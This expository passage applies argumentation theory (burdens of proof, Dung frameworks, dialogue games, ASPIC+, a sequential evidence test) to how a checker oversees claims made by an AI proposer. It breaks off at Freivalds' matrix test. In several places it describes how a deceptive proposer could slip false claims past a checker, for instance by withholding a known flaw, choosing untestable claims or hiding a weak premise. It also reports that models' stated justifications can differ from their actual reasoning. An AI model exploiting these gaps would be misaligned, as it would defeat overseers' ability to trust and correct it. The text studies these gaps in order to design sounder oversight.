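Many everyday arguments follow a recognisable pattern, or argumentation scheme, with a standard list of ways it can go wrong. In an argument from expert opinion, someone reasons that A is plausibly true because E, an expert in a field, says A, and A falls within that field. Walton's critical questions for this scheme are how credible E is as an expert, whether E's expertise is in the right field, whether what E said implies A, whether E is reliable, whether other experts agree, and whether there is evidence for A.

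Theories differ on what asking such a question achieves. On one theory, the question alone defeats the argument until the arguer answers it. On another, the questioner must first back it up with evidence. Gordon and colleagues think each theory fits some questions, and they use three types of premise to represent the difference.

| Type of premise | Before anybody questions it | After somebody questions it | Who must bring evidence |
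|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise | holds only if arguments for it meet the standard | no change | the arguer |
| Assumption | holds | holds only if arguments for it meet the standard | the arguer, once questioned |
| Exception | does not affect the argument unless arguments for the exception meet the standard | no change | the questioner |

When an argument relies on an expert E's assertion of a claim A, E's expertise and the assertion itself are treated as ordinary premises. E's credibility and the existence of evidence for A are assumptions, so the arguer must support them once they are questioned. Unreliability and disagreement among experts are exceptions, so the challenger must produce evidence of them, because it is easier to point to a few mistakes than to prove that E has never made one. The general principle is to give the burden of production to the party with better access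 to the evidence.

If the warehouse proposer quotes the developer of the sales report as saying that a zero total will do no harm, the checker can temporarily defeat the argument by asking what the developer bases this on. To dismiss the developer as unreliable, the checker would need an example of a past mistake. But if the proposer cites another language model as its expert, and only the company that built both models has the records of past errors, the principle of access would require the proposer to show that its expert was reliable.

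In these terms, Prakken's persuasion protocol treats every premise as an assumption. If N were an ordinary premise instead, it would fail unless the proposer supported it, even if the checker never questioned it.

### Nine models answer critical questions

A study published in September 2026 tried this kind of questioning on language models. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, used 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly right answer and nine models, several of which newer versions have since replaced. The procedure had four phases:

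1. The model gave a verdict on the dilemma. The researchers kept two texts, the reasoning before the verdict and the justification addressed to the reader.
2. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the main argumentation scheme in each text, usually from a list of thirteen, and adapted the scheme's critical questions to the dilemma.
3. The original model answered the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each scored the answers, and people settled disagreements about whether a defence had failed.

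The scores follow the philosopher Trudy Govier's criteria for a good argument: its premises should be acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient to support it. The judges marked each answer from 1 (not met) to 3 (fully met) on all three criteria. They then marked the whole defence for acceptability, relevance and sufficiency, where sufficiency meant whether it dealt adequately with the questions. The researchers converted the marks to a scale from 0 to 1.

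The models' averages ranged from 0.71 for Llama 3.3 to 0.89 for GPT-5.4. Of the 6,778 scored defences, 18.2% failed, meaning that they got the lowest mark on at least one criterion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 54.8% of the time and Llama 3.3 failed 50.6% of the time, and together they accounted for about two thirds of the failures. The other seven models failed between 1% and 12.8% of the time. Almost all the failures concerned grounds or sufficiency. The weak defences were about as long as the strong ones but contained more words such as "might" and "perhaps". Only 2.1% of all defences contradicted or abandoned the original argument.

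Henselmans and colleagues could read some form of the earlier reasoning for eight models, and all eight defended that reasoning slightly better than their justification, by about 0.04 or less. The comparison was uneven, because a model defending its reasoning could see both texts, while a model defending its justification saw only the justification. Every model also used a different scheme in the two texts for at least a fifth of the dilemmas. A person who questions only the published justification may therefore be testing an argument that played little part in the decision.

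Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both judge and contestant is an obvious weakness, although GPT-5.4 failed Claude's defences on sufficiency at nearly the same rate as Claude itself did. The two judges agreed in 89.6% of cases on whether a defence had failed, but two judges who each failed 18% of defences at random would agree about 70% of the time. Llama's result is also doubtful because the model often ignored the required answer format, so the judges were partly scoring a processing error.

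The scoring also discourages useful concessions. A model that narrowed its claim under questioning tended to lose marks, and the criteria could not distinguish a justified concession from an evasion, as Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge. In the warehouse dispute, the proposer's best move was to give up N and S and keep F. A checker that penalised every concession would teach a proposer to keep defending N.

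None of the scores measure whether a verdict was right. The judges could check the answers only against the text of the dilemma, so a fluent model could answer each question with another plausible statement. Critical questions produce more to check, but they help with an unverifiable claim only if the answers are easier to verify than the claim.

### Two defaults

When the checker can test neither a claim nor the proposer's answers about it, the verdict depends on the default. "Accepted unless refuted" passes all such claims, whether true or false, and "rejected unless shown" fails them all.

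In the audit of software patches described earlier, reviewers examined 77 suspicious patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but could not decide about the other 51. If those 51 divided in the same proportions, about 43 were wrong and 8 were right. The strict default would then be better unless losing a good patch did more than five times as much harm as merging a bad one. For patches that had raised no suspicion, the proportions could easily be reversed, and the lenient default might do less harm.

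The rule can also change the proportions. A proposer whose unverifiable claims are accepted has little reason to make them checkable, and a deceptive one will choose claims that nobody can test. Under the strict default, the proposer has to offer something the checker can verify.

According to Walton, criminal courts demand proof of guilt because they regard convicting an innocent person as worse than letting a guilty one go. Sometimes, though, the cautious default is to act as if an unproven claim is true. A person who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded should treat it as loaded. Similarly, if the proposer claims that a program contains a dangerous flaw, a maintainer might reasonably act on the claim before anyone has proved it.

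Both defaults resemble a traditional fallacy, the appeal to ignorance, which treats a statement as true because it hasn't been proved false, or as false because it hasn't been proved true. Walton describes it as a move from not being committed to A to being committed to not-A, and argues that this is sometimes reasonable. In one example, a customer claims compensation for a dress but has lost the receipt, and the dry cleaner's books show no record of it. The judge rules for the cleaner, because the customer had to prove that the cleaner received the dress. It would be fallacious for the customer to argue that the cleaner must have received the dress because the cleaner couldn't prove otherwise. A proposer makes the same kind of argument when it says that its patch is safe because the checker has found nothing wrong with it.

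The strict default avoids the fallacy as long as "rejected" means only that the proposer has not made its case. It would be a mistake to record the patch as faulty and count that as evidence in the next dispute.

Finding nothing can be evidence if the search was good. In Walton's example, a thorough FBI investigation finds no sign that a man is a spy, which makes it plausible, though not certain, that he isn't. Similarly, the proposer's text search is strong evidence that no other function calls the patched one, since it would normally find such a call. But it provides very little evidence about whether the patch is safe for a report that reads saved totals, since a search for calls would miss that report either way.

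A lenient default for the parts of a claim can undermine a strict default for the claim as a whole. In Dutch and Italian civil procedure, the judge must accept a factual claim that the other party does not dispute, even without evidence. Prakken and Sartor call this a burden of contesting. If the same rule applied to a patch, the proposer could put its weakest premise late in a long argument and have it accepted because the checker never reached it.

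### The endless "why?"

The main objection to the strict default is that nobody can prove everything. A checker could answer every reason with another "why?", and a true claim would never be accepted. If each answer introduced two new premises, ten rounds of questioning would leave 1,024 statements needing support. In Carneades, the arguments form a finite graph without cycles, so every chain of support must end. If every argument had premises, every premise was ordinary and nobody had accepted any statement, the premises at the ends of the chains would fail, and so would every statement that depends on them.

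Any workable system therefore needs agreed starting points, such as the context of undisputed facts described earlier. Walton notes that a statement all participants accept requires no evidence. Starting points stop the regress with little downside if the checker has good grounds for accepting them. They don't help with a claim that cannot be traced back to them in the available time, and a tired checker may agree to too much at the outset.

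A blunter remedy is to limit challenges. In Walton's account, the rules of the dialogue determine when somebody must answer a "why?" directly, so a designer could allow only one challenge to each statement, or a fixed number in total. The exchange then ends, but whatever remains open still needs a verdict. Some systems reject the claim when the rounds run out, which lets a checker block a true claim by using them up.

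Requiring the checker to give reasons for doubt, as with the exceptions in Carneades, would stop it from only repeating "why?". But in the cases that matter here, the checker cannot test the claim and usually has no evidence against it, so the requirement would turn "rejected unless shown" back into "accepted unless refuted". When a false argument is so long that neither side can find the flaw, the burden of proof alone decides the outcome.

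A weaker duty seems more promising. Prakken and Sartor describe undercutters, which attack the step from an argument's premises to its conclusion without claiming that the conclusion is false. In their murder case, the defence undercuts a witness's testimony by showing that the witness was a friend of the victim. The warehouse checker could likewise object that a text search finds calls but misses reports that read saved totals. The checker can give this specific reason for doubt without knowing whether any such report exists, and an honest proposer would then know what to check next. However, a checker with only a vague idea of how the reports work might not recognise the gap.

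Sometimes the parties disagree about who must give the next reason. *Dialogues About the Burden of Proof* (Prakken, Reed and Walton, 2005) adds moves for disputing the burden within the larger dialogue. Prakken and Sartor, in *Formalising arguments about the burden of persuasion* (2007), build such disputes into the underlying logic. A party that only wants to raise doubt may offer a counterargument no stronger than its target. The other side can reply that this party has the burden of persuasion on the point, and if that reply succeeds, raising doubt is not enough. Fixed rules prevent both sides from having the burden on the same question.

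Disputes over the burden of proof could go on as long as any others, so someone has to settle them. In *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues* (Prakken, 2008), a neutral judge does this. In the sample dialogue, a plaintiff demands 500 euros under a signed contract, and the defendant denies having signed it. When the plaintiff asks why, the judge rules that whoever relies on a disputed signature on an ordinary document must prove it genuine, so the defendant need not give a reason. Later the defendant produces a court document as evidence of insanity, and the plaintiff disputes that too. Because the document looks official, the judge rules that the plaintiff must prove that it is not. The plaintiff submits a laboratory report showing a forgery, but too late for the judge to admit it, and eventually loses the case.

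The late report shows that firm procedural rules can exclude good evidence, but the rulings quickly settle whether a "why?" needs an answer. In many proposer–checker systems, the checker both asks the questions and gives the verdict, so it would be ruling on its own duties. A maintainer can avoid this conflict of interest by fixing the burdens of proof before the exchange starts or by having someone else rule on them.

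## Which arguments survive attack

A burden of proof determines who loses when nobody supports a statement. Once both sides have given their arguments, somebody still has to work out which ones to accept. An argument defeated by an objection becomes acceptable again if something else defeats the objection, so comparing arguments two at a time is not enough. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a method that needs only a list of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, calls Dung's theory the generally accepted formal foundation of the field.

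### The patch dispute as a graph

Suppose the checker of the warehouse patch worries about what happens when several orders arrive at once. The code that handles this case is the program's concurrent path. The two sides make three arguments:

- A: the patch is safe, because the tests pass.
- B: the tests miss the concurrent path.
- C: the patch leaves that path alone.

B attacks A and C attacks B, so the dispute forms a chain, C → B → A. Formally, an argumentation framework is a pair (Ar, att), where Ar is a set of arguments and att is the set of pairs (x, y) such that x attacks y. Here Ar = {A, B, C} and att = {(B, A), (C, B)}. The framework leaves out everything else about the arguments, including what they claim and how good they are. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, give the standard definitions for a set S of arguments:

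- S is conflict-free if no member of S attacks a member of S.
- S defends an argument x if, for every argument that attacks x, some member of S attacks that attacker.
- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.

An admissible set is a position that someone could hold without contradicting themselves while answering every objection. The set {A, C} is admissible. The set {A} is conflict-free but not admissible, because it contains no answer to B.

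The characteristic function F takes a set S and returns every argument that S defends, so F(S) = {x ∈ Ar : S defends x}. The grounded extension is the smallest set that F leaves unchanged. In a finite framework, anyone can find it by applying F to the empty set and then to each result in turn:

1. F(∅) = {C}. Nothing attacks C, so it needs no defence. The empty set cannot defend A or B.
2. F({C}) = {A, C}. C attacks B, which is the only argument that attacks A.
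3. F({A, C}) = {A, C}. Nothing new appears, so the process stops.

The process always stops in a finite framework. Adding arguments to a set never reduces what it defends, so each step can only add arguments, and eventually there are none left to add. Here the grounded extension is {A, C}, and a checker that relies on it accepts the patch.

Dung also defined preferred and stable extensions. A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. In this dispute, {A, C} is the only preferred extension and the only stable one. Dung proved that the three definitions always agree in a finite framework with no loops of attacks.

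### A fourth argument

Now the checker adds one more argument:

- D: the patch changes that path through a shared helper, a function that several parts of the program call.

C and D contradict each other. If neither is stronger, each attacks the other, so the chain now begins with a loop, D ⇄ C → B → A.

| | Without D | With D |
|---|---|---|
| F(∅) | {C} | ∅ |
| Grounded extension | {A, C} | ∅ |
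| Preferred extensions | {A, C} | {A, C} and {B, D} |
| Stable extensions | {A, C} | {A, C} and {B, D} |

With D in the framework, every argument has an attacker, so F(∅) is empty and the process stops at the empty set. The set {A, C} is still admissible, because C attacks both B and D. But {B, D} is now admissible too, because D attacks C, the only argument that attacks either of them. The set {A, D} is conflict-free but not admissible, because B attacks A and neither A nor D attacks B.

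An argument is accepted if it belongs to the grounded extension, rejected if an accepted argument attacks it, and undecided otherwise. D doesn't attack A, but it makes C undecided. B therefore changes from rejected to undecided, which is enough to keep A out of the extension. Prakken notes that some people call such arguments "zombies", because they are not accepted but can still stop others from being accepted.

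Both versions of the dispute should worry a maintainer. In the shorter one, the checker accepted C only because nobody attacked it, and nobody had opened the patch to see which functions it changes. F(∅) contains every unattacked argument, checked or not, and the rest of the grounded extension is built on those arguments. An unverifiable claim is especially likely to end up in F(∅), since a checker that can't test a claim often has no argument against it.

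In the longer version, D was as unchecked as C. A single sentence that took no effort to write was enough to block a patch that may well have been fine. An argument can block others even if it attacks itself. If an argument X attacks both itself and A, and nothing else attacks X, neither X nor A belongs to the grounded extension.

Grounded reasoning therefore accepts a disputed claim only if accepted arguments defeat every objection to it, but it accepts any claim that nobody attacks. Without checks on claims, it can lose soundness by accepting a false claim that nobody attacked. It can also lose completeness if objections go unchecked, because a bad objection can keep a true claim from being accepted.

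Another problem is that some frameworks have no stable extension. If three arguments attack one another in a circle, no conflict-free set attacks everything outside it. A single self-attacking argument that nothing else attacks has the same effect, even if it is unconnected to the rest of the dispute. A program that accepted every argument found in all stable extensions would then accept every argument in the framework, because there would be no stable extension from which any argument was missing.

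### A game for the grounded extension

A checker doesn't need the whole grounded extension to find out whether it contains A. Modgil and Caminada, in *Proof Theories and Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, describe a two-player game that answers the question for a single argument. With the proposer defending the argument and the checker opposing it, the rules are as follows:

1. The proposer opens with the argument it wants to establish.
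2. The players take turns, and each must attack the argument the other has just made.
3. The proposer may not repeat an argument it has already used in the same line of play. The checker may repeat its own.
4. A player with no legal move loses that line.

The checker can also go back and try a different attack, which starts a new line. The proposer therefore needs a winning strategy, meaning a set of replies that wins whatever the checker does.

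Without D, the only possible sequence of moves is A, B, C. Nothing attacks C, so the proposer wins. If D is added, the checker can use it to answer C. Only C attacks D, and the proposer has already used C and may not repeat it, so the checker wins. If the rules allowed the proposer to repeat arguments, the players could alternate between C and D forever.

The proposer has a winning strategy exactly when its opening argument belongs to the grounded extension. To see why, number each argument in the extension by the step at which F first produces it, so C is 1 and A is 2. An argument enters at step n because arguments from earlier steps attack everything that attacks it. So whenever the checker attacks an argument numbered n, the proposer can reply with a lower-numbered one. The numbers fall with each reply, so the proposer never has to repeat itself, and every line ends at an argument that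 nothing attacks.

Now suppose the proposer has a winning strategy. Each line ends with an argument that the checker cannot attack. Since the rules do not restrict the checker's choice of attack, nothing in the framework attacks that argument, so it belongs to F(∅). The proposer's previous argument in the line may have several attackers, but the strategy includes a winning reply to each. Once those replies are in the extension, they defend the previous argument, so it belongs there too. Repeating this step shows that the opening argument is also in the extension.

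The ban on repetition reflects a property of the grounded extension called strong admissibility. Baroni and colleagues define a set as strongly admissible if each member is defended by a strongly admissible subset of the other members. Every defence therefore leads back to unattacked arguments. With D present, {A, C} is admissible but not strongly admissible, because only C answers the attack on C. The grounded extension is the largest strongly admissible set, so the proposer can establish A by presenting any strongly admissible set that contains it and ignoring the rest of the dispute. In *Strong Admissibility Revisited*, Caminada uses the same property to compare games for the grounded extension.

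The checker wins this game whether A is rejected or only undecided, but these outcomes may call for different actions. A maintainer might ask for more tests on an undecided patch but send a rejected one back to its author. *The Skeptic's Argumentation Game*, by Bowers, Xia and Ludäscher, reverses the roles. A Skeptic tries to show that an argument is defeated, and an Optimist tries to show that it is accepted. If neither can force a win, the game is a draw and the argument is undecided, which is what happens to A once D appears.

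Playing out every line can take a long time. Suppose each of the proposer's arguments faces two objections, and the same reply answers both. After ten rounds, the framework contains only 31 arguments, but a full winning strategy has 1,024 lines because it repeats the later arguments in every branch. A program can avoid the repetition by accepting the unattacked arguments, rejecting whatever they attack, accepting any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and so on. Modgil and Caminada recommend ordinary procedures for software and value the games mainly as explanations. A person short of time may still prefer a game, since one line at a time is easier to follow than a graph.

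### A more lenient game

A small change to the rules gives a game for preferred extensions. The proposer may now repeat itself but the checker may not, and the proposer must never use arguments that attack one another. Under these rules, the patch dispute runs A, B, C, D, C. The checker's only attack on C is D, which it has already used, so the proposer wins.

But somebody who proposed B would also win. The line would run B, C, D, and the checker could not use C again. Winning this game shows only that an argument belongs to at least one preferred extension, meaning that somebody can defend it consistently. On the same evidence, a proposer could win with "the patch is safe" and a critic with "the tests miss the concurrent path".

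The lenient game also needs an extra check that compares the lines with one another. Modgil and Caminada give an example in which the proposer wins every line separately but relies on one argument in one line and a conflicting argument in another. The grounded game doesn't need this comparison, because the checker can make any attack, and a proposer that contradicted itself could not have a winning strategy.

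A cautious checker should therefore use the grounded game, or at least demand more than membership of one preferred extension. Prakken points out that the right choice depends on the decision. A judge deciding whether a suspect is guilty should not pick one of two equally defensible stories, but a software agent with two conflicting goals may reasonably pick one goal to achieve something. A maintainer who must install one of two rival repairs tonight could use the lenient game to narrow the choice, but winning that game would be a poor reason to merge a patch that can wait.

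An intermediate policy is to accept only the arguments that belong to every preferred extension. In the patch dispute, this gives the same answer as the grounded extension, since {A, C} and {B, D} have nothing in common. But the two policies can differ. Suppose the checker objects that two orders arriving together could corrupt each other's totals. One reply is that the program works out totals before the orders enter a queue, and another is that it works them out afterwards, one order at a time. The replies contradict each other, but either would defeat the objection. The grounded extension contains neither reply, so the objection still blocks the patch. Each of the two preferred extensions contains one of the replies, so the patch belongs to both and the intermediate policy accepts it.

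Accepting the patch on this basis assumes that one of the replies is right. If nobody has checked either reply, both may be wrong and the objection may be sound. This policy also takes more work, because in the game Modgil and Caminada describe for it, the players exchange whole admissible sets instead of single arguments. The checker wins if it can build an admissible set that conflicts with every admissible set containing the disputed argument.

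### Where the attacks come from

Dung's theory takes the attacks as given. In practice, somebody must decide that D attacks C and whether C attacks D in return. Structured argumentation derives attacks from the contents of the arguments. ASPIC+, a widely studied system of this kind that began in a European Union research project, builds arguments from premises and rules. Modgil and Prakken, in *Abstract Rule-Based Argumentation*, define its main ingredients:

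- Axioms are premises that nobody may attack.
- Ordinary premises are open to attack.
- Strict rules guarantee their conclusions if their premises are true.
- Defeasible rules give a reason to believe their conclusions but allow exceptions.

If John was in Holland Park and Holland Park is in London, then John was in London. That inference is strict, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The step from "Jan says he met John in Amsterdam" to "John was in Amsterdam" is defeasible, because Jan might be lying.

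An argument can undermine another by contradicting one of its ordinary premises, rebut it by contradicting the conclusion of a defeasible rule, or undercut it by showing that a defeasible rule does not apply. One way to write the patch dispute in this form is:

| Argument | Ordinary premise | Conclusion by a defeasible rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | the tests pass | the patch is safe |
| B | the tests miss the concurrent path | passing the tests does not show that the patch is safe |
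| C | the patch leaves that path alone | the gap in the tests does not matter here |
| D | the patch changes a shared helper that the path calls | the patch does not leave that path alone |

B undercuts A, and C undercuts B. D undermines C by contradicting its premise. In ASPIC+, a premise also counts as an argument, so C's premise rebuts D in return, which produces the loop between the two sides.

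Preferences between arguments can break the loop. An attack on a premise or a conclusion fails if its target is strictly stronger than the attacker. Suppose the maintainer trusts C's premise more than D because the premise comes from a careful reading of the changed code. D's attack then fails, the attack on D succeeds, and A is accepted. If the maintainer prefers D because it comes from an automatic list of function calls, B and D are accepted and A is rejected. The verdict depends on a ranking that somebody has to supply and justify. Prakken mentions grounds for such a ranking, including the reliability of a test or the expertise of an adviser, and notes that people can argue about these as well.

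Even when the structure is written out, a premise can be accepted without anyone checking it. With no preferences, the grounded extension of the structured dispute contains three of the four ordinary premises, because nothing attacks them. One of these is that the patch changes a shared helper that the concurrent path calls. This premise is accepted even if nobody has looked for such a helper, although D's conclusion, which relies on it, remains undecided.

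Axioms carry a greater risk. If the proposer could enter "the patch leaves that path alone" as an axiom, D could no longer attack it, and A would be accepted whatever the checker found about the helper. The maintainer, not the proposer, should decide what counts as an axiom.

### What the matching results guarantee

Logicians call a dialogue game sound for a given type of extension if the proposer can force a win only with arguments that belong to an extension of that type, and complete if the proposer can force a win with every such argument. The game for the grounded extension is both sound and complete, so it gives the right verdict relative to the arguments and attacks supplied. This soundness is weaker than that of an interactive proof. It gives no bound on false passes, because the theorem doesn't cover whether the arguments are true.

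Suppose the patch does break the concurrent path, but nobody thinks of D. The framework then contains only A, B and C, and A belongs to its grounded extension. The proposer wins, and the maintainer merges a faulty patch even though the theorem holds. A proposer that knows about the shared helper may have good reason not to mention it. Prakken and Sartor say only that their own games produce the correct inferences "from a given body of information".

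More recent systems have similar guarantees. *Dialogue-Based Explanations for Logical Reasoning Using Structured Argumentation* (Ho and Schlobach, 2025) proves soundness and completeness for a dialogue that explains answers from inconsistent databases. In the paper's example, the database records that Victor is a teaching assistant on an undergraduate course and that he teaches both that course and a graduate one. The database's rules imply that anyone who teaches a course is a lecturer, that anyone who teaches a graduate course is a researcher, and that no teaching assistant is a lecturer or a researcher.

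The proponent argues that Victor is a researcher because of the graduate course. The opponent replies that Victor is a teaching assistant, and the proponent answers that he must be a lecturer and therefore cannot be a teaching assistant. The opponent concedes, but could have defended the contrary claim just as well, so the system reports only that Victor is "possibly" a researcher. At least one of the records or rules must be wrong, and arguing from them cannot reveal which.

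In *Explanation–Question–Response dialogue*, Castagna, McBurney and Parsons (2024) designed a protocol in which a person questions an AI system's explanation. They prove that dialogues in which the system successfully answers the questions correspond to admissible sets. Admissibility is a weaker test than the grounded game. In the patch dispute, {A, C} and {B, D} are both admissible, so an explanation of why the patch is safe could pass, as could an explanation of why the tests have not shown that it is safe.

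The theorems also concern whether the proposer can win against every possible attack, which a single conversation rarely shows. If D is in the framework but the checker doesn't use it, the proposer wins the conversation with an argument outside the grounded extension. A time limit can have the same effect. Modgil and Caminada suggest representing limited resources as limits on the depth and breadth of the lines the players explore. With a limit of three moves, the patch dispute ends after A, B and C, with the proposer ahead because the checker has no move left to play D.

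### Repairs and their costs

The most direct repair is to admit an argument only after the checker has confirmed its premises. Dung's framework can already represent this rule. Let Q be the argument "nobody has checked that the patch leaves the concurrent path alone", and let Q attack C, so that C is no longer accepted just because nobody has objected to it. In the dispute without D, the grounded extension is now {Q, B}, and A is rejected. A completed check adds an argument K, which attacks Q, and the grounded extension becomes {K, C, A}.

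Much depends on whose arguments need checking. Suppose the checker has confirmed that the tests pass but has not had time to examine B, C or D.

| Rule for admitting arguments | Arguments admitted | Grounded extension | Status of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | A, B, C, D | ∅ | undecided |
| Both sides need checked premises | A | {A} | accepted |
| Only the proposer needs checked premises | A, B, D | {B, D} | rejected |
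| Only the checker needs checked premises | A, C | {A, C} | accepted |

Requiring checks from both sides, though seemingly fair, lets the patch through here because it removes the objections along with the unchecked defence. A maintainer who wants to keep unverifiable claims out should require checks only for the proposer's arguments. This applies the strict default, "rejected unless shown", to each premise instead of the claim as a whole.

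The main drawback of this repair is the time it takes. If a check takes two minutes, a ten-minute review covers five premises, and an argument with forty would take 80 minutes. The checker can reduce the work by confirming only the premises the proposer needs to win. In the dispute without D, these are the premises of A and C. B's premise can stay unchecked, because B loses even if that premise is true. The repair also excludes any true premise that the checker cannot confirm in time, and it is only as reliable as the checks, which may pass a false premise.

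A maintainer who is more worried about unfounded objections could require support for attacks. D would then count only if the checker produced evidence, such as a list of the functions that call the helper. This stops an unsupported objection from blocking a good patch, but it brings back the lenient default, so a patch can pass because nobody had time to support an objection to it, as the last row of the table shows.

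The burden of persuasion offers a more selective remedy, since Prakken and Sartor do not let the party that bears it win a point on a tie. If the checker must show that the patch changes the concurrent path, D fails against an equally strong C and A is accepted. If the proposer must show that the path is untouched, C fails in the same tie, and so does A. This makes the choice explicit, but somebody still has to make it for each disputed point. Neither allocating the burden nor giving the arguments numerical strengths would make C or D easier to check.

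The weaker duty to give a specific reason for doubt would also help here. The checker would have to name the helper rather than say only that the patch changes the path "through a shared helper". The proposer or the maintainer could then search the concurrent code for calls to it, which takes seconds and would probably resolve the conflict between C and D. An honest checker can easily follow this rule when the fault has a definite location, but the rule works less well for timing faults. If an error appears only when two orders arrive within a few milliseconds of each other, a checker may have good reason to suspect it but no function to name.

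## When a passed check counts as evidence

Demanding checked premises helps only if the checks are good, and most checks let some false claims through. A maintainer who has seen a patch pass five tests still has to decide whether five is enough. Zhang and colleagues give a rule for this decision that limits how often the checker accepts a false claim, even if the checker sometimes makes mistakes and the proposer is trying to deceive it. The rule applies to claims that are definitely true or false, and requires checks with a known chance of catching an error.

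### A running evidence value

The review has five steps:

1. Both sides fix the claim and any records it refers to. If the proposer later revises its answer, a new review begins.
2. The checker chooses a tolerated error d and a maximum number of rounds, and sets an evidence value to 1.
3. In each round, the checker asks a question, the proposer answers, and the checker carries out a check.
4. If the check fails, the checker rejects the claim at once. If it passes, the checker multiplies the evidence value by 1/q′.
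5. The checker accepts the claim when the evidence value reaches 1/d. If the rounds run out first, it rejects.

With a tolerated error of 0.05, the evidence value has to reach 20. How fast it gets there depends on q′, which combines two numbers:

q′ = 1 − c(1 − q)

Here q is the false-pass bound, the highest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and c is the lowest chance that the checker performs the check correctly. The checker therefore performs the check correctly and rejects a false claim with probability at least c(1 − q). The formula assumes the worst case, in which an incorrectly performed check always passes a false claim.

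The checker may also ask for clarification, such as what an abbreviation means. The answer uses up a round without changing the evidence value, so a good explanation can suggest what to check next but cannot bring acceptance closer. Messages also have a length limit, and a proposer that exceeds it loses.

### Why false claims rarely get through

The soundness proof shows that, on average, a check does not increase the evidence for a false claim. Suppose the claim is false and the evidence value is M. The next check passes with probability at most q′. If it passes, the value rises to M/q′, and if it fails, the value drops to 0. The expected value after the check is therefore at most q′ × M/q′, which is M.

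The value starts at 1 and cannot be negative. If it reached 20 in more than one review in twenty, its average would exceed 1, which is impossible. Ville's inequality extends this reasoning to the whole review, so the checker can look at the value after every round and stop as soon as it reaches the threshold. The chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most d, whatever the proposer does. The rounds need not be independent, but q and c must hold after every possible exchange, including one in which the proposer gives accurate answers in a form that is hard to check.

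The evidence value is not the probability that the claim is true. Suppose a checker with d = 0.05 reviews 1,000 claims, of which 900 are false, and accepts 90 of the 100 true ones. It could also accept 45 of the false ones without violating its guarantee, and then a third of the claims it accepted would be false.

The guarantee also doesn't cover repeated attempts. If a proposer submits twenty different false claims, and each has an independent 5% chance of acceptance, there is a 64% chance that at least one is accepted. A system that lets a language model revise and resubmit its work therefore needs a stricter threshold. Dividing the tolerated error equally among twenty reviews would raise the threshold for each from 20 to 400.

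True claims have a weaker guarantee. Let a be the lowest chance that an honest proposer gives an adequate answer in a round. If an error-free review takes K rounds, the checker accepts a true claim with probability at least (a × c)^K. One bad answer or one checking error can end the review, so each extra check makes a true claim less likely to be accepted.

The tolerated error therefore sets a minimum length for the review, and the completeness target sets a maximum. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, q is 0.2, the tolerated error is 0.1, and the checker must accept at least 80% of true claims. The checker's reliability starts at 98.5% and falls by 0.1 percentage points with each check. Any length from two to eleven checks meets both targets in this example, but for some other values no length does.

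### The conference schedule

Zhang and colleagues' main example is a conference schedule. A language model proposes a schedule, along with a statement that it has no conflicts. Before the dialogue starts, the organiser lists all the schedule's requirements. Each session's speakers and room must be available at the scheduled time, and sessions that share a speaker or a room must not overlap. In each round, the organiser picks one requirement at random and asks the model for the relevant entries.

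Suppose Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. If the organiser picks that pair to check, the check fails no matter how the model defends the arrangement. If the organiser picks a different pair, an honest check passes and the conflict remains.

With 20 requirements and one conflict, a random pick finds the conflict one time in twenty, so q is 0.95. Each pass multiplies the evidence value by only about 1.05. That value is 19.6 after 58 passes and 20.6 after 59. The table shows how the number of passes changes with q and c when d is 0.05.

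| What the checker can rely on | q | c | q′ | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false claim violates at least 1 of 20 requirements | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 59 |
| The same, with a less reliable checker | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.955 | 66 |
| A false claim violates at least 1 of 100 requirements | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.991 | 332 |
| A false claim violates at least a tenth of the requirements | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 29 |
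| The same, with a less reliable checker | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 32 |

Random picks are a poor method for the short list. Because they can repeat, there is still a 36% chance after 20 picks that the organiser has never looked at the conflict. Going through the list once also takes 20 checks, and it shows for certain whether there is a conflict if the organiser makes no mistakes. If the organiser spots the conflict only 90% of the time when looking at it (c = 0.9), a single pass could miss it 10% of the time, which is too often. A second pass reduces that to 1% and brings the total to 40 checks, which is still fewer than the 66 needed with random picks.

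The fourth row is more encouraging because the length of the list no longer matters. If every false claim violates at least a tenth of the requirements, 29 passes are enough whether the list has a hundred requirements or a million. Sampling works well when errors are widespread, but it can easily miss an isolated one.

An unreliable checker can also reject true claims. If c is 0.9, the guaranteed chance of accepting a conflict-free schedule after 66 checks is about 0.1%. To guarantee 90% acceptance over 59 checks, the organiser would have to get each one right 99.8% of the time, even if the model's answers were always adequate. A tool that compares the times automatically might achieve that. Nobody has tested the protocol on human checkers, so it is unknown whether people can. An average success rate would not be enough, because c has to hold for the hardest check the proposer can arrange.

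The maintainer of the warehouse program is in a worse position than the organiser. Suppose the claim is only that the patch passes each of 400 listed tests, and the maintainer has time to run five. If a bad patch might fail only one test, five random passes raise the evidence value from 1 to 1.013, and the maintainer would need 1,197 passes to accept. Running all 400 overnight would take far fewer runs. If a bad patch had to fail at least 40 of the tests, five passes would raise the value to 1.69, and 29 would be enough. But the maintainer cannot assume this just because many bugs break many tests. The maintainer also has to choose the tests, because the proposer could pick five that even a bad patch would pass. Then q would be 1 and the passes would provide no evidence.

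### One error that half the questions reveal

For some claims, mathematics can ensure that an error does not stay hidden. Suppose a proposer multiplies two large tables of numbers, the matrices A and B, and claims that the product is C. Changing one entry of C makes the claim false, and checking randomly chosen entries would probably miss it. A test published by Rūsiņš Freivalds in 1977 avoids this problem:

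1. The checker picks a random column of zeros and ones, t.
2. It multiplies B by t and then multiplies A by the result.
3. It multiplies C by t and compares the two answers.

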